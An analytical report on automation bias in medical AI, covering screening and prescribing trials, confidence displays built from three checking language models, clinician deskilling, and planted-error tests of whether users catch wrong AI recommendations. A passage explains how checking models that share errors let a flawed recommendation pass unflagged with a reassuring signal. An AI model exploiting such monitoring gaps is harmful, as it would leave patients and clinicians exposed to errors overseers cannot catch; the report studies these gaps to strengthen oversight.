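Radiologists who could see the tag found cancers in these scans at little more than half the rate of those who couldn't, which is what automation bias would produce. They also spent a median of 16 seconds on each of these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag or alert.

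There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The gap rests on 45 cancers, so chance could explain it. Radiologists decided when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed. Scans tagged as normal may be quicker to read because they are easier. Radiologists who used the software also recalled slightly more of these women, which would be unexpected if they had stopped looking.

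In the study, little of the overall benefit depended on people catching the AI's misses. Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI than without it, and Eisemann and colleagues calculated that it would still have been 16.7% higher if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Checking those scans found 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, with about 95 recalls for each cancer found. The programme's good results came mainly from the AI finding cancers that people had missed.

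### Software that checks the clinician

The German software also had a feature that checked the radiologist's work. If she read a scan and found nothing suspicious, but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway, but 204 is still many more than the 20 that people found in scans the AI had tagged as normal.

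Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some of the clinicians had a tool based on a language model that reviewed their decisions during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped run the study.

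These results are encouraging, but they support a different safeguard from the one in the 2014 framework. In Nairobi, the software caught clinicians' errors. The clinicians had already formed their own view before any warning appeared, so they could compare the warning with it. For the same reason as in the Swedish trial, a lower overall error rate doesn't show how often clinicians recognised a wrong warning.

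Warnings also help only if people act on them. The German radiologists dismissed 52% of their alerts, and the figures above don't show how many of the dismissed alerts were correct. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes another large European screening trial, in which radiologists were less inclined to recall a woman flagged by AI than one flagged by colleagues. The researchers thought this could lead to missed cancers.

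Prescribing software is the classic example because it interrupts doctors often. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018), Nanji, Seger and colleagues found that staff at a large American hospital overrode about 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of overrides across all the alert types they studied were appropriate. If that share held for these three types, staff wrongly overrode roughly three in ten of these alerts.

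The usual explanation is that people who see frequent false alarms learn to click past the correct ones too. This is very plausible, and the high share of justified overrides fits it, but an override rate can't prove it, because a doctor might also dismiss a correct alert when she is in a hurry or doesn't understand it. The German radiologists saw an alert on fewer than 1 in 100 scans and accepted nearly half of the alerts, which is at least suggestive evidence for the usual explanation.

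Doctors who dismiss alerts by habit aren't judging them, so a high override rate is poor evidence of the independent review that the FDA's Criterion 4 is meant to protect.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that comes close to the case IMDRF had in mind. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

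Starting with full approval and relaxing it in stages is a sensible design, and it provides more oversight than most exempt software gets. It is too early for outcomes, but we can estimate how low an error rate the reviews could establish. If a physician checks *n* prescriptions and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), assuming the physician would recognise every error. If physicians recognise only half of the errors, as in the primary care experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, that upper limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

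| Prescriptions checked, no errors found | Error rate could be up to, if physicians catch all errors | Error rate could be up to, if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

For acne creams, an error rate of 1% may well be acceptable, and human doctors could easily do worse. But nobody will know which column applies without measuring how many errors the physicians catch, for example by slipping some wrong prescriptions in among the real ones.

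Weekly samples are better for confirming that nothing has gone badly wrong than for detecting a change in the error rate. With a sample of 20 and an error rate of 1%, about one weekly sample in five would contain an error. If a software update tripled the error rate to 3%, more than half of the weekly samples would still contain no errors. A physician would need to add up the results over months to see the difference, and by then the AI might have treated thousands of people.

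Patients could be better at detecting errors here, since acne is visible, they see it every day, and they can easily stop using a cream. But acne creams often irritate the skin at first and take weeks to work, so a patient on the wrong one may put up with it for a while, then buy something else without telling anyone. Contacting each of the first 500 patients after three months would pick up many of these cases. It would also measure how often errors are detected after a recommendation has been acted on, for a mild condition with a noninvasive treatment. The 2014 framework never had such a measurement.

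## Why do users miss errors, and what helps them catch more?

Users miss errors because checking a recommendation takes work, errors are rare, time is often short, and a wrong answer can sound right to someone who doesn't know the subject well. Long use of the software may also weaken the skill users need to check it. Researchers have tried remedies for most of these problems, but few have counted both the errors users caught and the good advice they rejected.

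### The work of checking

Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to choose a treatment herself and five minutes to check the software's choice properly. The software then saves her time only if she checks less. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and a full check reveals 60% of the errors, she will catch about one error for every seven hours of checking. For mild complaints, skipping the check may look like a sensible use of her time.

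Automation bias occurs even in people who have only one task, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions*, although researchers have mostly linked it to juggling several. Output that is hard to check may encourage reliance by itself.

A good explanation should make checking quicker. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested three formats for GPT-4's answers in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

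| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed (explanation also wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% (first item) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, but just as often as with the plain format, which gave almost no explanation. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. Its advantage over the plain format seems to have come from correct advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists accepted more of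 its correct diagnoses.

The ranked-list result casts some doubt on the FDA's 2022 guidance, which treated a list as safer than a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. The comparison is rough, though, because GPT-4 got between four and seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format, so the groups didn't see the same errors. The radiologists also didn't give their own answers before seeing GPT-4's, and some would have made the same mistakes unaided.

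Jabbour and colleagues tested image-based explanations, which made no clear difference to the harm from wrong advice.

### Rare errors

People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students labelled images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As the share of cancerous cells rose, misses became less common and false alarms became more common. A clinician looking for wrong recommendations has a similar task, and in a good product far fewer than 10% of recommendations will be wrong.

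The researchers then tested a remedy with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users label medical images for prize money. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. A third of the images were known cases mixed in with the rest, and the app showed the right answer after each known case. For some groups, 20% of the known cases were cancerous, and for others 50% were.

With 20% positive cases, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the noncancerous ones. With 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The extra positive cases seem to have made people more willing to call a cell cancerous, which doesn't mean they got better at telling cancerous cells from noncancerous ones.

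In clinical software, this trade-off could lead users to reject many correct recommendations for each additional error they catch. In the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations with 200 errors, raising detection by 10 percentage points catches 20 more errors. If false rejections also rise by 2 percentage points, users reject 196 more correct recommendations.

Another method did better. Some groups gave a probability for each cell instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the known cases to correct the tendency to guess too low, first for each person and then for the averaged answers of nine people. In the groups where 20% of the known cases were cancerous, the corrected averages missed about 9% of cancerous cells and falsely flagged about 3% of the others. A majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. But a clinic can't easily get nine opinions on a routine recommendation.

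The caution users feel after seeing an error may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if clinicians behave the same way, an obvious mistake will make them more careful only with the next patient.

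### Time pressure and deciding first

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on 28 pathology specialists, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it and the true percentage were on the same side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

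In 38 of 560 assessments with AI (7%), a specialist who had been right alone gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's mistake. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. But the estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The specialists also generally moved closer to the AI's estimates under time pressure.

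The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including many where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often specialists followed wrong advice. It may also include changes that the AI didn't cause, because someone estimating by eye can easily give a different answer two weeks later. The AI reduced the average error both with and without the countdown.

These results partly support the FDA's view that urgency worsens automation bias. Time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent, although the study was probably too small to detect a modest change in frequency. More time isn't enough to fix the problem, since the specialists who weren't rushed abandoned just as many correct judgements. In the primary care experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, unlimited time made almost no difference either.

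A more promising idea is for clinicians to decide before they see the advice, so they can compare it with their own view. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 American physicians and a customised GPT-4. Some physicians could use the AI from the start. The others wrote down their answers first, then the AI gave its own analysis and pointed out where it differed from theirs.

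The physicians who decided first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterward. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. They did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis.

This is weak evidence that deciding first doesn't help people catch errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI by itself scored slightly higher than either group of physicians, so following it was usually a good choice. A method that makes people more independent will look bad when the advice they're given is nearly always right.

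In the trial, the researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggest that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. A physician whose first diagnosis was wrong could therefore get what looks like independent confirmation of it. A better design would withhold the physician's answer until the AI has produced its own.

Deciding first also requires the clinician to do the whole task unaided every time. That may be acceptable for reading a scan, but it removes much of the reason to buy software meant to save time.

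### Wrong answers that look well supported

Many people worry that language models worsen automation bias because they write so fluently. This is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that tested it directly. There is better evidence on citations, which also make an answer look trustworthy.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a tool that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

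The cases where physician and software disagreed show a less comfortable pattern:

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but usually gave up their own correct answer when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when a passage concerned the right disease and drug but didn't establish the answer.

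We can use the CORA figures to estimate how well a lack of supporting citations would warn users of errors. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions, about 24 of which CORA answered incorrectly. If the warning appeared whenever most raters found no supportive citation, it would have flagged about 13 of the 24 wrong answers and about 25 of the 168 correct ones. The warning is useful, but it would have missed the other 11 errors, where most raters found support, and users are least likely to catch those.

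The study also tested the idea behind the FDA's Criterion 4 under favourable conditions. Every physician had already given their own answer and had to look at the basis for each CORA answer, with the relevant sentences highlighted. When CORA was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers.

The split by citation support is less certain than the overall result because it rests on only 48 decisions and the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely to think the citations supported CORA's.

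### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Confidence displays are meant to direct users' attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues showed that wrong advice can mislead even physicians trained to use AI. They then tested a confidence display in a second randomised trial, reported in the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

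All 72 physicians had trained to use language models, for at least 10 hours according to the trial's registry entry. Each worked through six written cases in a session of about 75 minutes and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The cases came in random order, and every physician saw the same recommendation for a given case.

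The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- **An accuracy anchor:** the top of the panel showed how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- **A traffic light:** three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the panel showed the average as a number and a colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was at least that high but below 100%, and green that it was 100%.

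The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each from a different company. GPT-5.1 had also produced the recommendations, so only the other two were checking another model's work.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016), so the true benefit could range from slight to very large. In the 2025 trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. If the two trials are comparable, the cues would recover about half of that loss.

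It isn't clear that the gain came from catching errors. The score, which Syfrah (2026) describes in its copy of the registry entry, gives 18 points for the best final diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable one. As in the 2025 trial, physicians earn further points for their reasoning and next steps. The score doesn't count how many wrong recommendations they rejected. If the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, very different patterns could produce them:

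| Illustrative pattern | Change on the 3 cases with errors | Change on the 3 correct cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians catch more errors | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 |
| Physicians use correct advice better | 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 |
| Physicians become more sceptical of everything | +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 |

The first pattern seems most natural because a red light should make people look harder at a flawed recommendation. But an orange or green light could also have persuaded hesitant physicians to accept good advice. Even if the 7.6 points came entirely from the cases with errors, a physician could have gained some of them by listing better findings while keeping the wrong diagnosis. Settling the question would require separate figures for rejections of wrong and correct recommendations.

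The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because the same group received both. Testing the anchor alone would be useful, since it requires almost no resources, whereas the traffic light requires running three models on every recommendation.

### When the checking models share the error

A second model helps only if it detects the first one's errors. This may have been easier in the trial than it would be in practice, because researchers inserted the errors deliberately. GPT-5.1 might well give low confidence to an error that someone inserted into its answer, but it is less likely to do so for an error it made itself, because whatever caused the error could also cause it to rate the answer as correct.

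The same problem can affect models from different companies if they were trained on similar texts. Suppose each of three checking models misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of errors will get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose all three miss the same 20% of errors, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Testing each model alone would still show a 30% miss rate, but about 20% of errors would now get past all three.

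Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three models give a wrong recommendation confidence scores of 95%, 95% and 70%, the average is about 87%. The physician then sees an orange light, which signals above-average confidence, even though the third score is only 70%. A display that turned red whenever any score was well below the usual accuracy would flag more such errors, but it would also raise more false alarms.

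Epping and colleagues found a similar problem with groups of people. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than a single student did on average. Most students leaned towards "not cancerous", so adding more votes made the group more likely to choose that wrong answer.

An error that every model shares could also become harder for the clinician to catch, because she would see a plausible recommendation with a reassuring light beside it. The experiment on citations suggests that apparent support can make people give up a correct answer. For a dose, a fixed upper limit or a separate calculation may be a better check than another language model because it is more likely to fail for different reasons.

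### Limited expertise and training

Users with less experience are usually easier to mislead. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care doctors and medical students on ear infections, using an index of automation bias in which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people. The index was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five years of experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten years, and 0.9 for those with more than ten. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathology specialists relied less on the AI.

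*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* compares two earlier studies of junior doctors and points out that the people who are easiest to mislead may also gain the most from good advice. Keeping the software away from inexperienced users to protect them could therefore deny them that benefit. Users also don't always know when they need help. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't match the software's accuracy.

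There is little evidence that training, the standard answer, helps users catch more errors. All the physicians in both Qazi trials had AI training, so neither trial could measure its effect.

General lessons about AI may be the wrong kind of training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends that clinicians practise in simulations with deliberately wrong AI output, make a first assessment without the AI, and pause whenever its output conflicts with the patient's condition. Practising on wrong recommendations is sensible because clinicians need to be able to catch them. But in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants showed no sign of improvement even with feedback after every case. Training might need to explain why each recommendation was wrong.

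### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on software for long enough may lose the ability to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to help spot growths. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others.

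The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 6.0-point drop was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

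However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which could be partly because their early rates were high by chance.

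The colonoscopies done with the AI switched on are another reason to doubt that lost skill explains the drop in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. If only their skill had changed, the AI should have made up for some or all of the loss. It may have made up for only part of it, but different patients or heavier workloads would also explain why detection was lower than before, both with and without the AI.

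If the effect is real, three months seems very quick for doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Such a lapse could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would be just as harmful to a patient whose growth the AI misses.

This study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without the software would prevent the loss of skill. The doctors did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period without AI, and their detection rate apparently still fell. Practice might work better if doctors found out afterwards what they had missed. The researchers call for randomised crossover trials, which would be a much better way to find out whether AI causes the loss.

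### Testing users with planted errors

Before selling the product, a manufacturer could measure how many errors users catch. It would recruit people like the intended users, give them realistic cases, and plant a wrong recommendation among correct ones. The FDA doesn't ask for planted errors in its advice on usability testing for exempt software.

The number of participants limits what a manufacturer can conclude. Suppose that each of *n* users sees one planted error, that they work independently, and that all of them catch it. The lowest detection rate compatible with this result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is:

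lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 15 users in a test catch an error, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is about 82%. At that rate, a random group of 15 users would all catch the error about 5% of the time. Showing a detection rate of at least 90% with the same confidence takes 29 successes out of 29.

| Users who catch the error | Detection rate is at least (95% confidence) |
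|---|---|
| 14 of 15 | 72% |
| 15 of 15 | 82% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 45 of 46 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Fifteen is a common size for these tests because the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. That is a reasonable number for finding problems with a screen design, which is the main purpose of such tests, but it is too small to establish a high detection rate. The guidance sets no minimum share of users who must succeed.

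IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability of medical devices, doesn't set one either. It requires manufacturers to identify how using a device could lead to harm and to test the finished design on the relevant tasks, but it lets them choose the number of participants. A manufacturer that treats a missed software error as a hazard should therefore test whether users miss such errors. One that lists only mistakes in operating the software, such as pressing the wrong button, could run a successful test that includes no wrong recommendations.

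A manufacturer planning for 29 out of 29 users to catch the error would also be taking a risk. Even if 95% of all users would catch it, the chance that 29 in a row do so is only about 23%. Recruiting more people and allowing for a few misses would be wiser. If users catch only about half of errors, as in the primary care experiment, the manufacturer would need nearly 100 users to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points.

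Showing each person several errors means a study needs fewer participants, but it yields less information than the number of results suggests, because more careful users tend to catch more of the errors they see. Suppose 15 users see 10 errors each, and the correlation between any two results from the same user is 0.3. The 150 results then provide only about as much information as 40 independent ones (150 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)).

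The choice of errors matters at least as much as the number of users. If 29 of 29 patients reject an insulin dose of 600 units, that doesn't show whether they would notice a dose of 6 units that should have been 4.5. The manufacturer should plant mistakes that its software made in earlier testing, including plausible ones. It should also include omissions, such as a patient whom the software wrongly leaves off a list. A regulator or notified body would do better to choose the errors, because the manufacturer has an incentive to pick obvious ones.

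Each user should see many correct recommendations for every wrong one, because frequent errors make people suspicious. The correct recommendations also let the manufacturer measure how often users reject good advice, at almost no extra cost. If 29 users each see one error and 20 correct recommendations, the manufacturer can check for false rejections 580 times.

### Measuring detection after release

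A test before launch can't show how users behave after six months of mostly good advice. One way to find out is to keep planting errors while people use the product, much as DiagnosUs mixes images with known answers into its users' work. This is fairly safe for scans, because a hospital can slip in old ones that have already been diagnosed. It is riskier for prescriptions, because the software would have to reveal the error as soon as the clinician accepted it and block the order before it reached a pharmacy. Fictitious patients would be safer, provided clinicians can't easily tell that they are fictitious.

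Planted errors might also improve detection by keeping clinicians alert, but then the manufacturer would have to continue planting them for the measured detection rate to stay valid. Too many could make clinicians distrust good advice, so the manufacturer should also track how often they reject correct advice.

The alternative to planting errors is to audit real cases. An independent expert reviews a random sample of recommendations, without knowing what the user decided, and marks those that were wrong. The manufacturer then checks how many of these the user had rejected. An audit uses the software's real mistakes and puts no patient at extra risk, but it takes much more work. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about 10 errors. If users caught 6 of them, the true detection rate could be from 26% to 88%. If users caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the range would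 be about 50% to 70%. An audit would need around 5,000 cases to be as precise.

Neither method measures whether anyone notices the harm after a user follows a wrong recommendation. To measure that, the manufacturer would have to follow up the patients for whom the audit finds wrong recommendations, and record who noticed the problem, when, and whether the harm could still be reversed. If an error is still affecting a patient when the audit finds it, someone must correct it at once, so the manufacturer can learn only whether anyone had noticed it by then.
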